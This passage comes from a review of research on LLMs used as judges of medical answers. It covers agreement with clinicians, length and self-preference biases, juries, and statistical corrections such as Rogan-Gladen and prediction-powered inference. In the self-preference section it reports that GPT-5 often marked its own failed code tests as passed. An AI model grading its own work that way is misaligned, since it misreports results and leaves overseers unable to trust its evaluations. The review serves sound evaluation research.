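Three judges graded the answers: Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM-70B (a version of Llama with medical training) and GPT-5 mini. They used a three-point scale for missing content, a five-point scale based on potential harm, and a checklist for each question. Their AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. The best result came from GPT-5 mini using the harm scale on HealthBench, and no judge did better than 0.56 on MedExpert. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have to review 90% to 92% of all answers, about as many as if they chose answers at random.

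DeLucia and colleagues compared the gaps that LLM judges and clinicians named in health answers. When both called an answer incomplete, the judge named all or nearly all of the clinician's gaps in 24.6% of cases and some of them in 45.2%. In the other 30.2%, they named entirely different gaps.

In one example, the clinician and the judge both marked an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy as incomplete, but for different reasons. The clinician marked it down because it didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge did so because it didn't say when to stop and seek help, such as after painful contractions, or which conditions rule out lifting, such as preeclampsia. Software that revised the answer using the judge's comments would add the information the judge found missing but still omit the clinician's warning.

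But the judge's points are sensible, and another clinician might have raised them. The study didn't compare the gaps that two clinicians name in the same answer, so it can't show whether 24.6% is low by human standards. Clinicians who write rubrics for the same case also disagree over what to require.

### How far to trust the comparison of reasons

GPT-5 mini, one of the three judges, also decided whether the reasons matched. Two of the researchers labelled ten examples by hand, but these went into the model's prompt as guidance and did not test its accuracy. The percentages are therefore best read as rough estimates.

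The HealthBench verdicts also came only partly from humans, because GPT-4.1 applied the clinicians' criteria. Of the benchmark's own ideal answers, 77% fell below the 75% threshold for completeness, which suggests that the threshold was too demanding. Clinicians gave the MedExpert verdicts directly, and the LLM judges did even worse on those, so the finding of poor discrimination doesn't depend on GPT-4.1.

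The checklist judges on HealthBench used the same criteria as GPT-4.1, which raised their AUC to between 0.85 and 0.93. DeLucia and colleagues rightly left these results out of the range of 0.49 to 0.66, and write that they also left them out of the comparison of reasons. But the counts reported for that comparison add up to 27,135 verdicts, and there could be at most 23,472 without the checklist judges on HealthBench. If the total includes those judges' verdicts, agreement on reasons was probably below 24.6% among the other verdicts, since a shared checklist makes it easier to name the same gap.

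### Inessential gaps and missed dangers

When the verdicts differed, one of the judges' two main errors was to fail an answer over a gap that the clinician considered inessential. This explained 50% to 81% of the cases in which only the judge called the answer incomplete, depending on the rubric, and was most common with checklists.

In other cases, the judge passed an answer because it didn't detect the omission that had led the clinician to fail it. This explained 49% to 77% of the cases in which only the clinician called the answer incomplete, and was most common with the three-point scale. For the invented answer about a sore knee, a judge might flag that it doesn't list every side effect of ibuprofen but miss that it lacks a warning about apixaban.

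Worked examples in the prompt changed the judges' errors but did not consistently make them better at telling incomplete answers from complete ones. On the three-point scale, Llama caught 4% of the incomplete HealthBench answers without examples and 47% with them. Its AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63, but GPT-5 mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58.

Examples apparently helped the judges find omissions but not tell which ones were dangerous. Across the judges, the share of misses in which the judge gave no sign of detecting the omission fell from 77.0% to 49.9% with examples, while the share in which it mentioned the omission but treated it as minor rose by 27.3 percentage points. Judges with examples also more often required specialist detail that a patient didn't need.

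### Six patterns from Polish medical exams

In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues turned multiple-choice exam questions into open questions. Experts and an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then marked models' answers as correct or incorrect, with the official answer for reference. Cohen's kappa between the experts and the judge was 0.649. The judge was slightly more lenient, passing 36% of the answers while the experts passed 30%.

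To find out why people and models disagreed, a senior physician reviewed 74 answers on which one expert had contradicted the unanimous verdict of seven LLM judges. The physician set aside three because the official answer was out of date, and labelled each of the other 71 with one or more of six patterns.

| Pattern | Answers | Expert accepted | Judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in unnecessary extra content | 14 | 0 | 14 |
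| Valid answer to another reading of the question | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Less detail than the official answer | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Medical term that doesn't exist | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| Real medical term used wrongly | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Medical term misspelled or written wrongly | 10 | 1 | 9 |

The judges seem to have graded mainly on whether a response contained the official answer. They passed responses that did, even when the rest included a serious error or an invented word, such as a hybrid of Polish and Latin, and usually failed those that didn't, even when they were reasonable replies to the question as written. For example, some questions had originally asked which of several statements was false. The options had been removed, so the models made up their own false statements. The experts tended to accept valid answers of this kind, while the judges tended to reject them.

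A reference answer helps a judge recognise a correct answer, but it can also narrow what the judge checks. This matters for evidence support because a patient may act on any sentence in an answer, including one the question didn't call for. Lasik and colleagues suggest that more explicit instructions could reduce some of the disagreements between judges and experts. For instance, a prompt could tell the judge to check every claim and to accept correct alternatives.

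The counts are less certain than the general pattern. Of the 71 cases, 28 came from the expert the researchers excluded as an outlier. Without that expert, the number of valid alternative readings falls from 20 to 7. The physician also labelled only disagreements, so the table doesn't show how often something like an invented term leads to a disagreement. The direction is still fairly clear for four of the patterns, and the missing answer options explain many of the alternative readings.

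### One impression across several criteria

A judge may also base its scores for separate criteria on a single impression of quality. In *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature*, three LLM judges and a group of experts scored 80 summaries for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency. On average, the correlation between the judges' median score and the experts' scores was 0.87 for the same criterion and 0.85 for different criteria, such as the judges' fluency and the experts' relevance.

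The judges' fluency score was thus nearly as good a guide to relevance as their relevance score. This may not be a flaw in the judges, because good summaries tend to be good in several ways at once, and the experts' own scores for the four criteria may have been just as closely related. The summaries also came from methods ranging from word-frequency formulas to language models, and such large differences in quality would make all four scores rise and fall together. But these results can't show that a judge would give a fluent but irrelevant summary a low relevance score.

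### The pull of length

LLM judges tend to give longer answers higher scores. In the Rwandan study, Williams and colleagues estimated how much the odds of a higher score rose when an answer was one standard deviation longer. The last column below shows the effect for an answer that would otherwise have a 60% chance of a high score.

| Grader | Odds ratio | Chance of a high score for the longer answer |
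|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 1.20 | 64% |
| MedGemma | 1.11 | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 1.20 | 64% |
| GPT-OSS | 1.98 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.57 | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.38 | 84% |

A longer answer may deserve a better score because it covers more, so the clinicians' ratio of 1.20 is a fairer baseline than 1. Against that baseline, GPT-5 and MedGemma had no excess preference for length, while Gemini's was very large. The prompt's instruction to ignore length wasn't enough for three of the five judges.

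Length bias is separate from strictness. GPT-5 was the strictest judge in the study but treated length almost exactly as the clinicians did. Claude came closest to the clinicians' average scores but rewarded length far more than they did. A team that chose Claude as a judge for that reason could still favour the wordier of two models.

Judges and experts may disagree partly because most of the judges penalized irrelevant content less than missing information. With such a judge, adding text to an answer would rarely lower its score. This is a particular problem when grading clarity, because experts often want a shorter answer.

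More recent judge models also tend to rank longer answers higher. In Ansari and colleagues' rankings of answers to 620 questions from practising US physicians, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places out of eight, after adjusting for the question, judge, answering model and answer order. Some of that rise may reflect better answers, but the study does not yet have physicians' grades to check this.

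*The Unreliable Judges* offers stronger evidence that length itself affects LLM judges' scores. The study compared 71 human experts with six LLMs as graders of written answers. The LLMs' scores rose with surface features such as length and varied vocabulary, while the experts' did not.

The researchers then looked for traces of verbosity in a judge's hidden states, the long lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. They altered those numbers directly, a technique called steering, and conclude from the effect on the scores that verbosity is a major cause of the judges' bias. Steering is better evidence of cause than a correlation, but changing the numbers linked to verbosity might also change how the judge represents related qualities, such as apparent thoroughness.

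Another test in the study avoids that difficulty by pairing answers with the wrong questions, which should have made every score low. Short answers lost their high scores, but long ones kept them. Better coverage can't explain this, because a long reply to a different question covers nothing the person asked about.

### Favouring answers of one's own kind

Models often grade their own answers because the best-known models are widely used both to answer questions and to judge answers. The German study by Philipp and colleagues introduced MedQADE, a benchmark of 3,800 medical flashcard questions that each ask for one missing term. Five models answered the questions, and then those five graded the answers along with four other models.

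The best judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the panel's majority (kappa 0.694) almost as closely as individual physicians agreed with the majority of their colleagues (average kappa 0.709). A judge with agreement this high can still be biased towards particular models.

Philipp and colleagues measured that bias as the share of its own answers that a judge marked correct, minus the average share that judges from other model families marked correct among the same answers. Four of the five models marked their own answers correct more often than the outside judges did, by 7.91 to 16.29 percentage points. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, did so less often, by 4.42 points. Judges were also more lenient toward another model from their own family in five of six comparisons, by 4.00 to 11.54 points.

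These figures probably mix favouritism with leniency. A judge whose pass rate was 10 points higher than other judges' for *every* model would also show a 10-point difference on its own answers. Judges were compared with other LLMs rather than with the physicians who had graded the same answers, so the figures don't show how many of the extra passes were mistakes.

In Rwanda, clinicians showed a stronger preference for answers by other clinicians than any LLM judge showed for answers from its own model family. Williams and colleagues report that clinicians' odds of giving a higher score were 2.65 times as high when another clinician had written the answer. The equivalent ratios for the LLM judges were 1.66 for Gemini, 1.23 for GPT-5, 1.05 for GPT-OSS and 0.79 for MedGemma, which tended to score its own family's answers slightly lower. None of the answers came from a Claude model.

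The German and Rwandan results use different scales, but they can be roughly converted. If an answer otherwise has a 60% chance of a high score, the clinicians' ratio raises that to 80%, Gemini's to 71% and GPT-5's to 65%. By this estimate, the clinicians' 20-point preference is larger than any difference in the German study.

The clinicians may not have been biased, since their colleagues' answers may have suited Rwandan health centres better. Williams and colleagues mention that LLMs outperformed clinicians in the project's original benchmark, which used these same human grades. The ratio of 2.65 therefore can't simply mean that human answers scored highest, and presumably depends on what else the statistical model took into account, such as length. If the ratio does reflect bias, a judge without that bias would seem too generous to AI answers when compared with the clinicians.

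### Separating favouritism from leniency

Rankings test self-preference more cleanly than scores do, because even a lenient judge can rank only one answer first. Ansari and colleagues found that all eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges didn't know who had written each answer. When the researchers revealed the names, the preference shrank by 0.09 places. Removing the rubric made little difference.

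Length explains only part of this preference. When their own answers were longer than usual, models favoured them less on single questions but more in longer conversations. Shared beliefs are another likely cause. A model that rates a certain drug as the best treatment will recommend it when answering and approve of it when judging. Clinicians who trained in the same system may favour one another's answers for the same reason. In both cases, graders will tend to overlook mistakes they would make themselves.

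In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether narrow yes/no criteria stop a judge from favoring its own output. On programming tasks, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. Taste can't explain that gap, because software could check whether each test had passed.

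The effect on HealthBench was smaller. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, Pombal and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, and Gemma-3-4B gave itself nearly 11. Llama models showed no such preference. These figures measure only how far a judge departed from other models, because the reference was the majority vote of five LLM judges, not physicians.

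Favouritism was also stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy, and it was relatively weak on criteria that checked whether the answer had followed an instruction. A model's grade for the clarity of its own answer is therefore more suspect than its grade for a specific fact.

Medical training doesn't seem to stop a judge from favoring itself, although the evidence is limited. *CLExEval* (2026) compared the scores that two models gave themselves with the scores other models gave them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-8B scored itself 0.096 higher than other models did, and the general-purpose GPT-4o-mini scored itself 0.051 higher. These differences, like the German one, don't correct for a model's general leniency.

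Judges may also favour AI writing in general. Pakull and colleagues found that their open-weight judges preferred model-written to human-written text when grading German clinical documents. Choosing a judge from a different company wouldn't remove that preference.

### A change of language

The Rwandan study also tested whether judges grade as well in Kinyarwanda as in English. Williams and colleagues measured the average gap, on the five-point scale, between each judge's scores and the clinicians' in each language. A positive number below means the judge was further from the clinicians in Kinyarwanda.

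| Judge | Change in the gap, in points | Change in strictness |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | +0.24 | More lenient |
| GPT-5 | +0.12 | Stricter |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.10 | More lenient |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | +0.05 | Stricter |
| GPT-OSS | −0.13 | Stricter |

The change of language mostly exaggerated the judges' existing tendencies. GPT-5 was too strict in English and became stricter, while Gemini and MedGemma were too lenient and became more so, though Gemini's change could be due to chance. GPT-OSS had also been too lenient, but it became stricter, which brought it closer to the clinicians. The changes almost cancelled out when averaged across all five judges, leaving a difference of only −0.005.

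Only MedGemma's change is larger than 0.2 points, which the researchers treated as a negligible difference on a single criterion. The comparison is also imperfect because the clinicians graded different questions in each language, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. The mix of answers differed too, because one answering model, Meditron-70B, could write only in English. The results suggest that a judge needs a separate check in each language, but they don't isolate the effect of language.

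Average scores may also miss the most important language errors. The Polish judges usually accepted invented or misspelled medical terms when they could work out the intended meaning. A patient who looks up such a term or repeats it to a pharmacist may not be able to work out what it means. The German result for Gemini 3 Flash is more encouraging, but those answers were only a word or short phrase long, so they left little room for errors of style or tone.

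### When graders decline to grade

In the German study, Philipp and colleagues told both physicians and LLMs to abstain if they lacked the medical expertise to grade an answer confidently. The researchers then divided the questions into four groups by how difficult the physicians had found them.

| Share of gradings in which the grader abstained | Easiest questions | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
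| Physicians (median) | 2.68% | 13.74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.08% | 1.38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.86% | 3.62% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.26% | 7.50% |

The physicians abstained about five times as often on the hardest questions as on the easiest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, the two LLM judges that agreed most with the physicians, never abstained in 19,000 gradings each. Seven of the nine judges abstained at most 0.51% of the time. The other two abstained more often and were the least accurate. Qwen3-4B abstained slightly less on the hardest questions than on the easiest.

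The physicians' pattern partly results from the method, because a physician who doesn't know a subject is likely both to call the question hard and to decline to grade it. Most of the ten physicians worked in neurology departments, while the flashcards covered medicine generally, so some abstentions probably reflect specialisation. The physicians also differed widely in how often they abstained. On the hardest questions, the middle half had abstention rates from about 7% to 41%.

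A language model might reasonably abstain less often than a neurologist, since it has broad medical knowledge and can see the flashcard's answer. But Gemini 3 Flash never abstained, and it disagreed with the physicians' majority on about 12% of the answers in the shared set of 200 questions. Without abstentions, its grades couldn't be used to identify which answers a physician should check.

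## Calibrating the judge against expert ratings

Researchers can use a sample of expert-graded answers to improve an LLM judge's instructions, pick a better judge, combine several judges, or correct the results statistically. It makes sense to start with the instructions, because a statistical correction can't fix a criterion that rewards the wrong thing.

### Repairing the criteria

When Hisada and colleagues adapted HealthBench for Japan, over a third of the problems they fixed in quality control came from the original criteria rather than from translation. One rubric, for a breastfeeding mother taking an antidepressant, deducted 10 points for recommending a change to her dosing schedule without consulting her psychiatrist, but added 7 for suggesting that she split or skip doses. Another deducted 8 points for good advice on what to do while waiting for an ambulance. One criterion broke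 off mid-sentence.

A judge that applies such criteria exactly as written will disagree with any sensible physician. The physicians fixed the first rubric by turning the 7-point reward into a 10-point penalty, and the second by reversing the sign of its points.

Small changes to a criterion's wording can greatly change how many answers meet it. A literally translated criterion about chest pain required answers to give Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 answers to a Japanese user met it. After the Japanese number was substituted, 48 did. Drafting, review and grading together were budgeted at one hour of physicians' time per case.

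### Using expert-graded examples

The next easiest step is to put a few expert-graded answers in the prompt. In DeLucia and colleagues' study of completeness, examples led one judge to flag far more incomplete answers, but they did not consistently improve the judges' ability to tell complete answers from incomplete ones.

Researchers with a hundred or so graded answers can instead train a small model on them. Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues (2026) did this for French medical questions in *Who Judges the Judge?* Their judge decided whether an answer was equivalent to a reference answer. For the test, a physician graded 500 answers from five models and accepted 150.

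Before training, the small model Phi-3.5-mini accepted 409 of the 500. The researchers trained it on 184 examples, which they built from 100 expert-graded answers by swapping some answers between questions and paraphrasing some references. They first trained the model to imitate the physician's verdicts, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for matching them.

Training raised the judge's accuracy from 47% to 71%, but a judge that rejected every answer would have scored 70%. The trained judge rejected 75% of the unacceptable answers, up from 25%, and accepted 63% of the acceptable ones, down from 98%. It became stricter, but it probably also got better at telling acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, because correct rejections rose by more than correct acceptances fell. However, the gains in F1 and in correlation with the physician were not statistically significant.

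### Choosing among nine judges

Comparing existing models takes less work than training a judge. Hisada and colleagues tested five models as judges for the Japanese version of HealthBench, with different settings for how long they reason before answering, which made nine candidates in total. Two physicians had graded one answer for each of 77 cases, and the research team had settled their disagreements, giving 997 verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion.

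The researchers fixed the rules before comparing the candidates:

- The main measure was balanced F1, which, like macro-F1, gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria.
- They would exclude a judge if more than 1% of its verdicts were unreadable after ten retries, if more than 1% were cut off, or if it agreed with itself on less than 90% of items across three gradings.
- A judge counted as no worse than the best if the 95% interval for the difference stayed above −0.03.
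- Among those judges, they preferred one they could run themselves, then the cheapest commercial one.

| Judge | Balanced F1 | Average error in case scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.851 | −0.046 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | 0.847 | −0.130 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.846 | −0.141 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, medium reasoning | 0.825 | −0.080 |
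| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reasoning | 0.824 | −0.192 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, low reasoning | 0.820 | −0.109 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low reasoning | 0.820 | −0.192 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 | −0.219 |
| One physician against the other | 0.756 | |

The top four judges were practically tied on F1, so the researchers could choose among them on other grounds. They used Qwen as the main judge and Gemini with low reasoning to check it. Gemini cost about a seventh as much per verdict as Claude Opus.

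All nine judges were stricter than the physicians, but by very different amounts (last column). An answer's score normally lies between 0 and 1, so GPT-6.1-Sol's average error of −0.219 is large. Extra reasoning did not help, and Qwen did significantly worse with it than without it.

### Does an adjudicated standard favour the judge?

All nine judges agreed with the adjudicated standard more closely than the physicians agreed with each other (0.756). The comparison favors the judges, because an adjudicated standard is a steadier target than a single physician's verdicts.

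The physicians' agreement with the standard was 0.858 and 0.898, higher than any judge's. This comparison unfairly favors the physicians, because their verdicts helped create the standard. When they agreed, their shared verdict normally stood, and when they disagreed, the adjudicators had to side with one of them. The two physicians agreed 75.6% of the time, so their agreement with the standard had to average about 87.8%, however good or bad they were, which matches the observed average of 0.878.

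A better benchmark would be a third physician whose verdicts hadn't helped set the standard. There wasn't one, but we can roughly estimate how often such a physician would match the standard. If physicians make independent errors at the same rate, agreement of 75.6% implies that each is right about 86% of the time. If the adjudicators were also right on 86% of the disputed items, a third physician would match the standard about 82% of the time. The best judge would still be ahead, but by about 3 percentage points instead of nearly 10.

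The judges did less well in a further check in the paper, which used 52 cases for which HealthBench's public data include individual physicians' verdicts on English answers. Judges working in English had a balanced F1 of 0.667 to 0.674 with those physicians, who reached 0.728 with one another. The answers and the language were different, so this doesn't overturn the Japanese result, but it suggests that the judges' apparent superiority depends partly on the adjudicated standard.

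### What a jury can fix

If some judges are too strict and others too lenient, averaging their scores should cancel part of the error. Williams and colleagues tried this with the five judges in the Rwandan study. They built three juries, each a weighted average of the judges' expected scores, and counted the criteria on which each jury matched the clinicians.

| Grader | How the weights were chosen | Criteria matched, of 11 |
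|---|---|---|
| Jury 1 | Smallest total absolute error | 5 |
| Jury 2 | Smallest total squared error | 4 |
| Jury 3 | Equal weights | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 alone | | 4 |

The best jury gave Claude a weight of 0.45, Gemini 0.38 and MedGemma 0.16. It matched the clinicians' scores on only one more criterion than Claude alone did. That gain may not appear on new answers, because the researchers fitted the weights to the clinicians' scores on the same eleven criteria they used to count matches, and they describe no test on separate data.

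Weighting the judges equally did much worse than using the best single judge. The same could happen in studies that average their judges, as MedHELM did, without checking whether the errors cancel.

A jury of judges helps only where its members make different mistakes. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest scores it combines, so no weighting could correct the scores for demographic bias, where nearly all the judges' scores were perfect.

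Judges from different companies may still make the same errors. In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) averaged the scores that Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 gave to 330 diagnoses of patients in South African hospitals. Panels of two specialists had scored the same diagnoses. For the main diagnosis, the averaged scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the panels' scores, slightly better than the 0.64 to 0.65 for each model alone.

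The jury was no better than o3 alone at recognizing risky diagnoses. The researchers counted a severe error when a panel considered a diagnosis risky and a judge rated its safety at least three points higher than the panel did on a five-point scale. The rate was 4.2% for the jury and 3.2% for o3 alone. At least one judge made a severe error on eight diagnoses, and most of the judges did on five of those.

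### Correcting the scores

The South African jury was also about a point too strict. Rouillard and colleagues corrected the scores with *isotonic regression*, which maps each judge score to the expert score that fits best, but never maps a higher judge score to a lower expert score. For example, it might turn a judge's 2 into 3.1 and its 3 into 3.8. They fitted a separate curve for each judge and criterion and tested the curves on answers not used for fitting.

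| Jury's score | Points too low before | Points too low after | Typical error before | Typical error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.89 | 0.00 | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| List of possible diagnoses | 1.27 | 0.00 | 1.72 | 1.14 |
| Clinical reasoning | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| Safety | 0.93 | 0.00 | 1.67 | 1.33 |

The typical error here is the root mean squared error, which counts large errors more heavily. Calibration removed the excess strictness, but the jury's typical error was still a point or more. The jury's rank correlations with the panels barely changed, as expected, since calibration keeps scores in the same order.

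Simply adding 0.89 to every diagnosis score would have worked almost as well as the fitted curves. It would have reduced the typical error from 1.37 to √(1.37² − 0.89²), or about 1.04, compared with 1.00 for the curves. For a small expert sample, adding a constant for each criterion is a reasonable first attempt.

Rouillard and colleagues also compared the calibrated jury with a second set of expert panels that had rescored 30 of the diagnoses, and found that the jury did as well or better. But they had adjusted the jury, but not the second panels, to the first panels' standards, which gave the jury an advantage unrelated to medical judgement.

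### Correcting a rate

Researchers often need only an overall figure, such as the share of answers that make unsupported claims. They can correct that figure even if they can't tell which individual grades are wrong.

Suppose a judge flags 18% of answers as unsupported. Its *sensitivity* is the share of truly unsupported answers that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of supported answers that it does not flag. Measured against expert grades for a sample of the answers, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90.

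Let *t* be the true rate of unsupported answers. The judge flags 80% of those and, by mistake, 10% of the rest, so the flagged share is

flagged = sensitivity × *t* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *t*).

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With these numbers, *t* = (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.08/0.70, or 11.4%.

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it.

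Of 1,000 answers, 114 are unsupported. The judge flags 91 of these and 89 of the 886 supported answers, for a total of 180 flags. About half the flags are false alarms, and the correction doesn't identify which ones.

The corrected rate is also uncertain because the sensitivity and specificity are estimates. If the expert sample contained 90 supported answers, the true specificity could plausibly be between 0.84 and 0.96, which would put the corrected rate between about 3% and 18%, before allowing for any error in the sensitivity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty and a way to choose which answers experts should grade to narrow the interval.

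The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by *J* multiplies any error in the numerator by 1.4 when *J* is 0.70 and by 5 when it is 0.20.

### The correction in Med-HEAL

*Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) applied the correction to five models that answered 962 questions about patients' hospital discharge notes. GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched a reference. Three medical students graded 100 answers from one of the models, BioMistral-7B, and their majority vote served as the standard. GPT-4o accepted 83 of the 87 answers the students considered correct and 2 of the 13 they considered wrong.

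| Answering model | Judged correct | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 53.8% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.1% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.4% | 96.3% |

With *J* at 0.80, the correction makes every gap between models 25% wider. Scores above about 77% rise and scores below it fall.

The whole adjustment depends on how GPT-4o graded 13 wrong answers. If it had accepted one of them instead of two, BioMistral's corrected score would have been about 53%, and if it had accepted three, about 42%. The three students' majority vote is also a weak standard because agreement among them was low (kappa = 0.287).

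Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Liao and colleagues say GPT-4o rejected 37 of the 100 sampled answers, but their results table shows 15. They also tested having each model criticise and revise its own answers. With this method, BioMistral's uncorrected score fell from 53.8% to 50.8%, but its corrected score rose from 48.1% to 50.4%. The correction formula can only stretch the scale, so it can't turn a fall into a rise, and at least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different run.

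### Combining many judge grades with a few expert ones

*Prediction-powered inference* is another way to compute a corrected total. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientists in fields such as astronomy and protein research who have a few real measurements and many predictions from a machine-learning model. It gives valid confidence intervals without any assumption about how the model makes its predictions, and better predictions make the intervals shorter.

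The judge scores every answer, and experts score a random sample. The method estimates the judge's average error from that sample and subtracts it from the judge's overall result. Suppose the judge flags 18% of 5,000 answers. In a separate random sample of 200, it flags 19% and the experts flag 12%. The judge is 7 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 18 − 7 = 11%.

A refined version, called PPI++, also decides how much weight to give the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the estimate as

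λ × (judge's average on the other answers) + average of (expert's grade − λ × judge's grade) in the sample.

Setting λ to 1 gives the calculation above. Setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's ratings and gives the experts' 12%, and setting it to 0.5 gives 9 + 12 − 9.5 = 11.5%. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is badly biased, so researchers can choose the λ that makes the estimate most precise.

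For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, the best λ is about 0.5. A λ of 1 would make the estimate slightly less precise than one based on the experts' grades alone, because it would bring in too many of the judge's errors.

The method saves more expert work when the judge's grades follow the experts' more closely. If the judge has graded a very large number of answers and λ is at its best value, *n* expert grades are as informative as *n*/(1 − *r*²) would be without the judge, where *r* is the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts'.

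| Correlation between judge and experts | What 200 expert grades are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 220 |
| 0.58 (the judge in the example) | 300 |
| 0.9 | 1,050 |

A mediocre judge therefore saves surprisingly little expert time if the aim is an accurate total. But the result can be trusted whatever the judge's faults, as long as the experts rate a random sample of the same kind of answers.

### When error rates depend on the answering model

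Liao and colleagues measured a judge's error rates once and used them to correct the scores of every answering model. This reduces the need for expensive expert grades, but it works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates whichever model wrote the answer.

The French study by Belmadani and colleagues shows that correcting a judge's results with its overall error rates can be badly wrong when those rates differ between answering models. One judge, MedGemma-27B, accepted 92% of the acceptable answers from one answering model and only 47% of those from another. Over all 500 answers, its sensitivity to acceptable answers was 0.720 and its specificity was 0.717. The last column below shows the results of the Rogan-Gladen correction when those overall rates are applied to each answering model's 100 answers.

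| Answering model | Average length, in characters | Accepted by the physician | Accepted by the judge | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1,620 | 37% | 65% | 84% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1,853 | 35% | 48% | 45% |
| MedGemma-4B | 1,909 | 34% | 48% | 45% |
| LLaMA-13B, medical version | 121 | 29% | 26% | −5% |
| Qwen-4B, medical version | 296 | 15% | 20% | −19% |

The correction made the scores much worse. The judge's rates were an average of 13 points from the physician's before the correction and 27 points after it. Two of the corrected rates are below zero, which is impossible, and in practice researchers would report them as zero. The gap between Qwen3-4B and the medical LLaMA was 8 points in the physician's grades, 39 in the judge's raw grades and 89 after the correction.

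The judge was more lenient with the three models that wrote long answers and stricter with the two that wrote short ones. The correction uses overall error rates, which average these two tendencies, so it magnifies the judge's preference for long answers as if it were a real difference in quality. The correction also fails, though less badly, for Qwen-80B, a judge whose pass rates were closer to the physician's. It increases the average error in Qwen-80B's pass rates from 4 points to 11.

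These figures come from one physician's grades of answers from fairly small models, and other answering models may differ less. But Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in a general knowledge test. On biology questions, one judge's *J* was 0.09 for answers from one model and 0.38 for answers from another. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better.

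The judge's agreement with doctors can also vary between answering models, even when the task seems simple. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate how strongly chatbots' answers advised seeing a professional, from no disclaimer to an urgent referral. Two doctors rated 60 answers from each of four models.

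| Answering model | Weighted kappa, judge and doctors | Weighted kappa, one doctor and the other |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.707 | 0.756 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.602 | 0.583 |
| GPT-4o | 0.558 | 0.756 |
| Grok-3 | 0.415 | 0.714 |

GPT-4o graded Claude's answers as well as a second doctor did, but it did much worse on Grok's. Grok's answers averaged 785 words against Claude's 215, and GPT-4o may have overlooked advice or misjudged its strength in so much text. Grok's answers can't have been unusually ambiguous, since the doctors agreed well on them.

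Reis and colleagues chose GPT-4o because it agreed best with the doctors overall among five candidates. On Grok's answers, however, the smaller GPT-4o-mini agreed better with them, with a kappa of 0.527. Overall agreement may therefore not show which judge is best or worst for a particular chatbot. A low kappa also doesn't show whether the judge rated Grok's referrals too high or too low, so researchers can't use it to correct the comparison between chatbots.

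Fiedler recommends estimating *J* separately for each answering model and calculating a confidence interval for the difference between models. Researchers shouldn't use the same error rates for different models if the interval excludes zero, and doing so may still be unsafe if it includes zero, especially with a small sample. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ stayed reliable when the judge's error rates differed between models, because it used expert grades of each model's own answers.

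Comparing five models with 200 expert grades each takes 1,000 grades, which would cost about $9,200 at the Rwandan clinicians' fee of $9.17 per answer. Each new version of a model may need another 200 grades, at a cost of about $1,800.

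## Deciding which grades can be left to the judge

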